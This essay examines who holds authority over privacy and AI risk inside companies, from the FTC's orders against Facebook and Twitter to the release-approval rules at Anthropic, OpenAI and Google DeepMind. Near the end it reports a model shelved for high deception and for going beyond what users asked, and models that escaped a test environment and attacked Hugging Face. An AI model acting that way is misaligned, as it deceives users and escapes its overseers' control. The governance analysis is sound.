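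Two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, voted against the settlement because they thought it too weak. They objected that it held no executive personally liable for the earlier violations, and the order settled the claims against both Facebook and its officers and directors.

### Who decides a product review

Before Facebook launches or changes any product that uses personal data, it must review the privacy risks and record the outcome. If the risk is material, as it would be for a completely new product, the company must also write a statement listing the data involved, the risks, the safeguards, and any other known safeguards the company rejected and why. The compliance officers send these statements to the chief executive and the assessor every quarter, and the FTC can ask for them.

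If the thermostat company were under this order, somebody would have to write down in the summer that the company had considered asking customers for consent and decided against it because most would refuse. The product manager might not want to put that in a document the regulator could read, but if the manager did, the service could still start on 1 October.

The order allows a review to end in rejection but doesn't specify who decides, so Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, chose its own process. According to the edition of Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* that covers 2024, a team of privacy experts decided what a project had to change before launch. If the product team disagreed, the dispute went to product and policy leaders and finally to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The privacy team could therefore delay a launch, but Zuckerberg could overrule it. The order strongly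 protected the officers from dismissal, but it let the company give the final decision to Zuckerberg, whom they might need to oppose.

Meta also divides the job in two. Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for product, runs the internal programme, while Erin Egan, the chief privacy officer for policy, deals with governments and outside experts. The officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied drew much of their influence from doing both. Protti may need outside contacts less, since the order already gives colleagues a reason to listen to him.

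### Thousands of reviews and billions of dollars

By January 2024, Meta had spent $5.5 billion on privacy since 2019 and had more than 3,000 people working on it (Protti, 2024, *Investing in Privacy*). A year later, Meta (2025) put the spending at more than $8 billion, well above the original penalty. The company was reviewing an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month. Product teams spent six to eight weeks planning privacy work twice a year, and engineers' performance reviews covered privacy.

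No privacy office described by Bamberger and Mulligan came close to this size. Protti said the company realised in the summer of 2019 that it needed to invest about ten times as much in privacy, which suggests the settlement was a major cause of the growth. European law had also recently become stricter, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal had damaged the company's reputation, so some of it might have happened anyway.

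Meta reported how many reviews it did, but not how many led to a rejection or major change. At 1,400 reviews a month, Zuckerberg would receive a list of about 4,200 decisions each quarter. The order lets him certify compliance after reading a summary of the riskier decisions. His signature is better evidence that a reporting system exists than that he has considered each decision.

### The assessor's findings and the 2023 dispute

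The first outside assessor was Protiviti, the consultancy that published Moore's article on the standing of privacy officers. In July 2021 it reported "gaps and weaknesses" in the programme (Insurance Journal, 2023). In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to set up an effective programme. It said the most serious deficiencies and the "sheer number" of gaps posed substantial risks to the public (quoted in Wilson Sonsini, 2023). Large parts of the public version of the accusation were blacked out, so outsiders can't judge which gaps mattered.

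Meta replied that it had spent "vast resources" on an "industry-leading" programme. The American Action Forum, a think tank, objected that the FTC was relying on the first of a series of assessments when the next was probably due that summer. The objection is reasonable, because under the order the first assessment covered only the programme's first 180 days, and a new programme of this size was bound to have gaps. But the FTC said that its own staff had also investigated. A coalition of campaign groups concluded, in a letter published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), that the 2020 order had been ineffective.

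The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. It also wanted to stop Meta from releasing any new or changed product until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. This would have given an outsider a power to block releases that no officer inside the company had. But a gap in one part of the programme could then have held up an unrelated and harmless product.

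None of these proposals had taken effect by late 2026, because Meta and the FTC were still arguing over whether the FTC could change the order. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) records the main steps. Meta asked a federal court to block the change in May 2023, and the judge refused in November. MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions* reports that he thought he lacked jurisdiction and that an appeals court reversed his decision in May 2025. In a second lawsuit, now on hold, Meta is challenging the FTC's powers on constitutional grounds.

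The dispute didn't simply follow party lines. In January 2025 the commissioners rejected Meta's objections to their power to reopen the order. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican who became chair that month, agreed with the decision and part of its reasoning (*Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). In April 2026 the government was still defending that power in court, arguing that Meta knew when it settled that the law let the FTC modify its own orders (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt*, 2026). In November Meta's lawyer told the judge that only the court had jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

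The original terms remained in force throughout. But an order that a regulator can't quickly revise may fall behind changes at the company. Five years after Protiviti reported its findings, the FTC had not managed to impose any new obligations based on them.

A state eventually acted faster, when a New Mexico judge ordered Meta in October 2026 to pay $25 billion for what the judge called "systematically broadcast" lies about its privacy practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. Some of the statements came after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in 2018. The ruling doesn't establish that the programme created under the order failed, since Meta may have made some of the statements before the programme existed.

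### Automated reviews and fewer reviewers

NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (May 2025) reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. Until recently, people had done almost all of them. The assessments covered privacy and "integrity", meaning risks such as harm to children or the spread of false information.

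Under the plan, product teams fill in a questionnaire and the system assesses the risk from their answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*. Meta replied that it would automate only low-risk decisions, leave complex cases to people, and put products in the European Union through a separate process. It told TechRepublic that it was streamlining decisions as its programme matured. A former executive warned that the change would create higher risks. Another person NPR interviewed thought that a company wanting both speed and quality would have to use more AI, as long as people checked it.

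In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Protti told staff that the company had moved from individual manual reviews to more automated ones and no longer needed as many people in some areas. The next edition of Meta's *Privacy progress update*, covering 2025, reports an average of 1,800 reviews a month, almost 30 percent more than before, but no longer gives totals for spending or staff. It describes hundreds of standard requirements built into the review system, such as deleting a user's data within a set time after a request. Senior experts decide unfamiliar cases, and the company turns their decisions into new requirements.

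Automation has advantages for routine changes. A person is unlikely to add much by checking the hundredth request to move a button, and software can check whether engineers have built a safeguard they promised. Meta says it has tools that do this. But the system is risky because it depends on the product team's description of its own plan. An automated reviewer would have found no problems in the forms of the engineers Waldman described who ticked "no" in every box.

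The order requires a privacy review but not that a person carry it out. It protects Protti's post much more firmly than the posts of the people who supply him with information. An officer can keep the title, the committee's protection and the quarterly signature while losing reviewers who might have noticed something missing from a questionnaire. The order also covers only privacy, so Meta could weaken its integrity reviews without violating the order.

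### Three resignations at Twitter

Twitter's first settlement with the FTC, in 2011, barred it for 20 years from misleading people about the security and privacy of their information. In May 2022 the agency alleged that Twitter had violated the settlement, and the company paid $150 million and accepted a stricter order. Musk completed his purchase in late October, and the company began laying off half its staff on 3 November, including its AI ethics team. Fortune (2022) reported that the cuts also removed a security team that oversaw how Twitter shared users' data with advertisers and researchers.

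A week later Lea Kissner, who ran information security, resigned along with Damien Kieran, the privacy chief, and Marianne Fogarty, who was in charge of compliance. They left the day before Twitter had to send the FTC a compliance report, according to The Record's *FTC tracking developments at Twitter with 'deep concern' after CISO resigns* (2022). Kissner wrote publicly only of a "hard decision".

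According to Engadget's *More Twitter privacy and security executives abandon ship*, Twitter's engineers would now be responsible for making sure their work complied. A lawyer for the new owner assured staff in a memo that any breach was "the company's liability". That was a fair description of fines, but employees had good reason to doubt that the company would bear all the consequences of misleading the FTC, because a jury had convicted Uber's former security chief a month earlier.

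Within days of Twitter's change of owner, the three executives who knew most about its obligations had resigned. Facebook's order makes it hard for the company to remove a compliance officer, but no order can make a qualified person stay. If an owner cuts the officer's staff and ignores the officer's advice, resigning may be the only effective protest left, but it also removes the person best placed to object next time.

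Twitter's obligations under its FTC order remained in force after its top privacy and security staff resigned. IAPP's *Twitter's top privacy, security personnel resign amid company changes* (2022) reported that an FTC spokesperson said the new order gave the agency "new tools" and that it was ready to use them. Senators also demanded answers, and a press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Colleagues Seek Answers from Twitter on FTC Compliance*, noted that more than 80 percent of the workforce had left by April 2023. The FTC demanded documents and testimony, including from Musk. Twitter, by then called X, asked a federal court in California to end the order and block Musk's deposition, and in November 2023 the judge refused.

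The best evidence that the order affected a decision involves employees below the chiefs. In December 2022 Musk told staff to give outside journalists full access to Twitter's systems so that they could write about the company's past decisions. In February 2024 Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, told Congress that long-serving security employees had stepped in and looked up material for the journalists instead of giving them direct access. She believed that following Musk's instruction would probably have put Twitter in breach of the order. Khan had a stake in this account, because House Republicans were accusing her agency of harassing Twitter. Still, it describes employees changing their owner's instruction without a long-serving privacy chief to back them.

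A consent order can therefore give leverage to employees whose jobs it never mentions. An engineer can object to an instruction by pointing out that it would break the company's promise to the government, without having to argue that it is unwise. This works only while someone who knows about the promise still works there and is willing to speak up.

### The limits of two famous cases

The FTC had accused both Facebook and Twitter of breaking an earlier order, so they may be worse than most companies at keeping such promises. Their problems are weak evidence of how an order would work at a company whose managers wanted to comply. Each company was also controlled by one person, which makes outside authority more necessary and probably harder to use.

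Neither case has a good comparison. Nobody can know how Facebook would have acted after 2019 without the settlement, and Twitter's new owner changed its staff, finances and products at once. A company without an order might have lost the same three officers in the same week. The cases also don't show whether an order written for one company would suit a start-up with 50 employees, which couldn't support a committee, an assessor and thousands of reviews.

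Some of the missing evidence exists. Meta's written statements on risky products should record which safeguards it rejected and why. A researcher who could compare these statements with the finished products might be able to count the designs the privacy office changed. The public has no right to read the statements, though the FTC does.

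## AI officers in companies that use or sell AI

Few companies are under a consent order that requires them to appoint particular officers, so most decide for themselves whether to put someone in charge of AI and what that person may block. Researchers, professional associations and consultants have begun to count these posts, but their figures differ widely because they ask different people about different jobs.

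### How many companies have an AI officer

The highest count covers officers whose main job is usually to promote AI. JD Supra's *The State of AI* reported that in a 2026 survey of nearly 110 large companies, 38.5 percent had a chief AI officer or an equivalent, up from 33.1 percent a year earlier. *Survey Finds Corporate AI Adoption Moves From Experimentation to Deployment at Scale* (Werner 2026) identifies the survey's author as Randy Bean, an industry adviser, and its respondents as senior data and AI executives. Companies without such executives were probably less likely to take part.

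*Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (Frimpong and Botchey, 2026), an academic survey of senior managers at 351 organisations in six world regions, found far fewer chief AI officers. Its regional figures add up to 39 organisations with a chief AI officer (11 percent), 99 with a "responsible AI lead", 93 with an AI governance committee, 45 with an AI risk or compliance officer and 8 with someone who audited algorithms. Frimpong and Botchey found organisations partly by searching for announcements and job advertisements about AI governance, so even these shares are probably too high for companies in general.

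The most detailed evidence on who does AI governance work comes from a spring 2024 IAPP survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries. The IAPP published the results with Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) reported that 77 percent of the organisations were working on AI governance but that very few had a separate department for it. The privacy department had the main responsibility in 22 percent of organisations, legal and compliance in another 22 percent, and IT in 17 percent. Privacy offices had taken on some AI duties much more often than they led the work, in 59 percent of cases, compared with 57 percent in an earlier IAPP survey.

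Many respondents to IAPP surveys work in privacy. Ashley Casovan, who runs the association's AI Governance Center, conceded in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* that this "introduces a little bias". A survey of engineers might show privacy offices playing a much smaller part in AI governance.

IBM gave its chief privacy office oversight of AI, and the office added AI questions to its existing privacy assessment system. IBM later renamed it the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology and placed compliance specialists in the business units. At the recruitment company Randstad, which department led the work depended partly on individual staff. Legal staff noticed the risks first and brought in the IT department, and the programme moved back towards privacy and compliance after the chief technology officer left.

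Some privacy offices are probably taking on AI work with fewer people. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for a report published in January 2026. The median size of a privacy team had fallen from eight people to five in a year.

In the IAPP survey, the most senior person working on AI governance was a vice president or above in 61 percent of organisations, but one of the top executives in only 11 percent. This person reported to the chief lawyer in 23 percent of organisations, the chief executive in 17 percent, the chief information officer in 14 percent and the chief risk officer in 4 percent. The reporting line usually depended on which department was in charge of AI governance. Where IT was in charge, 43 percent reported to the chief information officer, who often buys and runs the systems that need checking.

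Frimpong and Botchey's respondents named the chief risk officer as the AI officer's boss more often than anyone else, in 48 of 282 answers. Almost a fifth of the respondents' organisations were banks, insurers or other financial firms, which may explain the difference from the IAPP's figures. Another 79 respondents did not know whom the AI officer reported to, although Frimpong and Botchey had asked for senior people who understood their organisation's AI governance. The right to escalate a dispute is probably rarely used in those organisations.

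### The proposal for a chief AI risk officer

Charles Cresson Wood, a lawyer and management consultant, argues in *The Urgent Need for a Chief Artificial Intelligence Risk Officer (CAIRO)* (2025) that companies need a separate officer for AI risk. Many companies also put their chief AI officer, whom some call an "AI evangelist", in charge of AI's risks, which Wood considers a conflict of interest. He would have the chief AI officer report to the chief information officer or chief operating officer, and the AI risk officer report to the chief lawyer or chief risk officer. He compares this arrangement to the old rule that one person makes out a cheque, a second reviews it and a third signs it.

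The risk officer would also look for dangers that people miss when they check one system at a time. If most firms in an industry use the same AI model, for example, a single flaw could interrupt trading on several stock markets or cut off a region's electricity. The officer would prepare plans for such events, arrange insurance and brief the directors. To find out whether it needs a risk officer, a company would list the AI risk tasks that need doing and compare them with the tasks its staff already do.

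Wood relies mainly on what happened when privacy and security chiefs reported to the chief information officer. In a shorter version for ISACA, he wrote that business goals often overrode their concerns. He gives no figures, but his account fits the small study of bank risk officers who did worse when they reported to the chief executive. He also suggests that combining the two jobs helps to explain why so many AI projects fail. He puts the failure rate at about 85 percent in one article, and the share that companies cancel or abandon at 30 to 50 percent in the other. Projects fail for many reasons, so neither figure supports his case much. Wood sells a book of ready-made AI risk policies and would gain from the appointments he recommends.

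One objection is that companies already employ experts in privacy, security and law who could do the work. Wood replies that these people are overloaded and seldom know much about AI. ISACA's figures on shrinking teams support his claim that they are overloaded. But a company could hire AI specialists into an existing office, as IBM did. Fuelle and Sentinella found that 67 percent of respondents were confident of complying with the European Union's AI Act where the privacy department led on AI, compared with 52 percent overall and 36 percent where IT led. They conclude that the privacy department is one of the better places to put the job. These figures measure confidence rather than compliance, though, and many of those respondents were judging their own departments.

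Another objection is that having two chiefs makes it harder to know who is responsible. In *The Chief AI Officer*, Dayaratna (2026) argues for a single executive who answers for AI strategy, results and risk together. Microsoft, which sells software for building and managing AI agents, sponsored the publication. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the United Kingdom whose companies used AI in their main business, and ten raised the need for clearer responsibility. Still, one executive can answer for the results while somebody else checks the risks. Combining the two jobs, as the American government does with its chief AI officers, removes that check.

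Wood makes a better case for a separate reporting line than for a new title. Suppose the thermostat company's privacy officer already reports to the chief lawyer and reviews the model that estimates when houses are empty. If the company also appoints a chief AI risk officer, each officer may assume the other has examined the model. But if the chief information officer both runs and reviews the model, a separate officer would add a check the company lacks. Even then, Wood mostly describes an officer who raises difficult questions and persuades others to act, which is less than stop authority.

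### What 161 studies found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) reviews what people who build and oversee AI have told researchers about their work. It uses "responsible AI" as a broad term that covers fairness, privacy, safety and transparency. The nine researchers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and checked both the papers these cited and the papers that cited them until they found nothing new. They included 161 peer-reviewed studies of people working in industry, published up to August 2025, and read them all without help from generative AI.

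Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies. Only three used contextual inquiry, which involves observing people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review therefore relies mostly on what people said about their jobs, as Bamberger and Mulligan's research did. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, and most dealt with older kinds of AI rather than systems that generate text or images.

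Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published papers that met the inclusion criteria. They therefore know the field well, but they have an interest in its standing and, in some cases, in the reputation of a large AI company. Those interests are least likely to explain their least flattering finding, about weak support from employers.

Deng and colleagues found that the work had become more professional. In the earlier studies, individual enthusiasts tested for bias when they had time, sometimes after a chat with a colleague or a complaint from outside. Studies from 2023 onwards describe people with dedicated jobs, regular testing procedures and internal review committees. Some employees' performance targets now include producing good documentation. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they felt that others were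 taking AI ethics more seriously. Because it followed the same people, that study is stronger evidence of change than a comparison of different people in different years.

More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than building and selling products. Responsible AI teams had too few people, especially designers and policy specialists, and their members often came from technical jobs. Product teams set deadlines that left little time for more than superficial testing. Leaders often resisted when the work cost money or delayed a launch. Some practitioners burned out, and others moved to jobs with better resources. These problems tended to be worse at start-ups than at large companies.

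The count of 120 papers shows how often researchers heard the complaint, not what share of companies it applies to. People who do this work have a reason to want more money and staff, and researchers who study obstacles tend to find them. But different teams using different samples reported the complaint in studies from 2019 to 2025, so it is unlikely to come from a few unhappy interviewees.

### Three early interview studies

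Three of the best-known studies describe the period before most companies had formal posts, and are now best read as history. In 2019 Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd published interviews with "ethics owners", their term for people whom Silicon Valley companies had put in charge of ethics. They argued that these people had to work within three beliefs common in the industry: that clever engineers could settle ethical questions by themselves, that technical tools would solve most problems, and that a company could practise only as much ethics as the market would tolerate. Deng and colleagues cite the study as showing that some staff were told to respond to public scandals, and ideally avoid them, instead of looking for harmful bias.

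In 2021 Bogdana Rakova and colleagues published interviews with practitioners at large companies that built or used AI. Most of the companies acted only after something had gone wrong, often when the press or a customer noticed. Employees commonly worked on these problems on top of their official jobs and got little credit for it in performance reviews. The interviewees wanted companies to look for harm in advance and to reward people for finding it.

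Sanna Ali and colleagues reported in 2023 on technology workers formally responsible for bringing ethics into products. The work was hard because their companies organised everything around launches, managers judged success by numbers that ethics work rarely produced, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers depended on. Raising a concern could put their careers at risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups. They spent much of their time asking product managers for resources and early involvement in projects, and they often presented ethics as a way to improve the product.

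*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 product managers in the United States and a survey of 303 people in product management jobs, mostly in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. In Ali's account the product manager makes the decision, but these managers described themselves as upholding standards that senior leaders had set, rather than deciding for themselves what was acceptable. They could review their own team's work or protect personal data without much help, but they needed backing from above to delay a product or commission an audit. Some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely where leaders were committed, although that is the largest of several estimates and does not prove that the leaders caused the difference.

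An AI officer who spends months winning over a product manager may be persuading someone who does not feel able to stop the launch either. In that case, the right to escalate matters more than a good relationship with the team, because the people who can stop the launch are more senior.

### Google, Twitter and Microsoft

Between 2020 and 2023, three of the most prominent responsible AI teams lost their leaders or were laid off. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the other co-leader, saying she had broken its security rules.

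In 2021 Twitter's team, led by Rakova's co-author Rumman Chowdhury, published tests in which the company's automatic photo cropping favoured white people over Black people and women over men. In response, Twitter began to show most photos uncropped. The company still laid off members of the team in November 2022.

At Microsoft, a team called Ethics and Society helped designers apply the company's AI principles to their products. The technology newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in 2022, and that Microsoft had now laid off the rest. An executive had told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly.

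Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes rules for the whole company and reviews "sensitive uses", such as systems that could injure someone or affect access to a job or a loan. The office can set conditions, including limits on who may use a system. In June 2022 its head, Natasha Crampton, announced that Microsoft would withdraw tools sold as able to read emotions from faces, as part of applying its new internal standard. So the office's rules could lead Microsoft to withdraw a feature already on sale. It is less clear whether the office could block a launch that Microsoft's top executives wanted, and none of the studies described here reports how often it refused a use.

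Microsoft lost the people who worked beside designers, though it kept those who wrote the rules. Privacy officers told Bamberger and Mulligan that they relied on similar staff in the business units to hear about plans early. Microsoft said at the time that it had added responsible AI staff to its product teams, which may have made up for some of the loss.

### AI officers and the seven conditions

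*Legal mandate.* The AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them, but it does not create a protected post like the data protection officer's. Expected regulation still seems to prompt companies to act. Deng and colleagues found that companies often wrote policies, created posts and found money before a law took effect. They also warned, citing Edelman and Waldman, that regulators risk "symbolic compliance" if they ask for procedures without checking what the procedures changed.

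Both surveys found that many officers report to lawyers or risk chiefs, which is roughly what Wood recommends. The figures do not show whether those officers can go to the board without their boss's permission.

Of the surveys described here, only Frimpong and Botchey's measured AI officers' authority to stop a system. Of the 285 people who answered, 58 said that their organisation's most senior AI governance role could approve or veto AI systems. Another 113 called the role advisory but influential, 56 said it covered only documentation and compliance, 39 called it symbolic, and the rest were unsure. These numbers are only a rough guide, because at least 131 of the 351 organisations had no formal AI governance role, so some respondents must have described a post that did not exist. The survey also did not ask how often the veto had been used in those 58 organisations.

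Deng and colleagues describe non-technical posts in particular as fragile and insecure, and the events at Google, Twitter and Microsoft fit that description. A European data protection officer who takes on AI is still legally protected from dismissal for data protection work, but that protection probably does not cover objecting to an AI system that uses no personal data. The extra duties could also create a conflict of interests if they include deciding how AI systems use personal data.

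IBM has AI governance staff in its business units, but most companies seem to have little money for them. Among respondents to the IAPP survey whose privacy department led on AI, 66 percent reported an AI governance budget below $100,000, which might not pay for one experienced specialist. Only 8 percent of organisations were recruiting for AI governance.

Customers, as well as regulators, can put outside pressure on companies. Two studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers asked for it. A customer can see whether an explanation exists but usually cannot tell whether an officer objected to the product. Deng and colleagues report that review boards with outside members are still rare and often lack clear authority.

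In the survey that JD Supra reported, most companies without a chief AI officer left AI to the chief data officer or a similar office, and 85.5 percent of companies said their chief data officer focused on innovation and growth. An executive with those goals has little reason to refuse a profitable system. Rewarding staff for good documentation poses a different risk, because it may produce the kind of paperwork Waldman saw in privacy offices. None of these surveys recorded whether AI officers' bonuses depend on how much AI the company adopts.

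## Who can stop a release at the leading AI developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell AI models, so an officer who blocks a release there holds back the company's main product while rivals keep selling theirs. If the officer wrongly approves a release, much of the harm could fall on people who neither own nor use the model, as the public bears part of the losses when a bank fails. Each company has published a safety framework that sets out which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. These frameworks and a few other documents show who may stop a release.

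### What the published rules provide

On paper, Anthropic gives its safety officer the most power. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires the company to have a "responsible scaling officer", who approves relevant decisions to develop or release models. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the officer jointly decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. Since both must approve, the officer appears to have a veto, but the policy has no procedure for when they disagree.

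In October 2024 Anthropic named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as its Responsible Scaling Officer. A founder is hard to sideline, which could make a refusal to approve a release more credible. But anyone who holds both jobs judges models that their own research staff helped make. European courts treat a similar overlap as a conflict of interest for data protection officers.

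Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of these decisions afterwards. The Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The board and the Trust must approve a risk report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the danger its model adds to what already exists. Suppose a new model could help a small group make a biological weapon, but a rival already sells an equally capable one. Anthropic might argue that releasing its own model would change little, but the chief executive and the officer could not act on that argument without approval from the board and the Trust. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026).

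Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The company dropped that promise, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It now commits to delay mainly when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when every rival at that level has contained the risk and Anthropic has not. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, saw some value in the new risk reports, because Anthropic can use them to signal that the whole industry's risk is unacceptably high even if Anthropic itself proceeds. The greater flexibility is a disadvantage for the responsible scaling officer. One privacy chief told Waldman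 that a specific rule would help in arguments with executives, and the officer now has fewer such rules to cite.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence on a model and can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates can approve or reject the recommendation.

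The head of preparedness runs much of the work behind that advice. When OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025, the listing put the holder in charge of the technical strategy and execution of the framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The job does not include decision authority. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. It lists the head of preparedness among the people who may propose changes to the document, while the legal department decides which changes are needed.

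Outside directors hold the strongest formal check on OpenAI's chief executive. According to OpenAI (2025), the board's Safety and Security Committee has the authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on the committee at first but left in September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but he would not say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

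Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. At Anthropic, anyone making that kind of argument would have to take it to the board and the Trust.

Google DeepMind relies on committees to approve releases. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, in the version of February 2025, sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without safeguards. Once a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. General release has to wait until a corporate governance body accepts that argument. The framework gives three councils as examples of such bodies, two at Google DeepMind and one at its parent company, Google. Company leaders run at least two of them. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025),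 a Google DeepMind post, names Shane Legg, a co-founder, as head of one council and the company's chief operating officer as co-chair of another.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises on a release | Staff who draft the risk report, with comments from colleagues and sometimes outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer together | Chief executive or a delegate | A governance council |
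| Who can overrule | Board and Trust, when marginal risk is central to the case | Board's Safety and Security Committee | No rule in the framework |
| Who can dismiss the safety officer | No rule in the policy | No rule in the framework | No single officer |

The three frameworks are weakest in the last row of the table, since none protects an officer from removal the way Facebook's settlement with the FTC did. The decision to remove an officer is left to ordinary management, which in most companies means the chief executive.

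### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026. On 28 September the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report, relayed by Reuters, that it had scrapped the release after poor results in alignment tests. These tests check whether a model does what its makers and users intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributed the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers.

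*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that OpenAI scrapped the model a day before its developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. A company that only wanted to look cautious would probably not have chosen that week.

It is harder to tell how much authority Jain had. Safety staff supplied the reasons for the decision, but OpenAI's framework gave the final decision to the leadership. Jain and Altman had not publicly disagreed beforehand, and an officer's power to stop a release shows only when the chief executive wants to go ahead. The framework's thresholds also mainly measure what a model can do, whereas GPT-6.1 failed on how it behaved. The decision therefore probably rested more on judgement than on a rule that bound Altman, and he could decide differently next time.

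Dylan Scandinaro, the officer whose title most suggests control over such decisions, had already left his post. He joined OpenAI from Anthropic in February 2026 as head of preparedness and stayed in the role for about five months. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. By both accounts, senior staff in separate teams now handle separate risks.

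The reorganisation came weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August the company slowed its work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the highest threshold for cyberattacks. *Path to Astra* explained that by 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision. The company could evidently hold back a model without a separate head of preparedness, but outsiders can't hold anyone to account for the decision if they don't know who made it.

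Jackson approved of the September decision but thought OpenAI should not have been the one to make it, since the next company might choose differently under the same commercial pressure. The government had already intervened once. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration had asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. The administration was making a request rather than using a standing legal power to approve models.

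### Three dismissed researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

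Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't tell who is right. An AI developer has good reasons to keep some information secret, including weaknesses an attacker could use, and an employee who works closely with an evaluator could disclose too much. A company could also use confidentiality rules to remove people whose findings were inconvenient, and its announcement would read much the same in either case.

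The company made this decision about employees who held no protected post. A European data protection officer in the same position could at least have invoked the GDPR's ban on dismissing officers for doing their jobs. The three also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, this also harms Jain and the Safety Advisory Group, who depend on researchers to tell them about problems in a model before its launch.

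### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Amodei wanted the time for work on security and alignment and said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

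This was the chief executive's decision. The responsible scaling officer may have urged it in private, but Amodei announced and explained it, and the company's policy did not require it. Anthropic had clarified in April that it could pause development whenever it saw fit, even when the policy did not require a pause.

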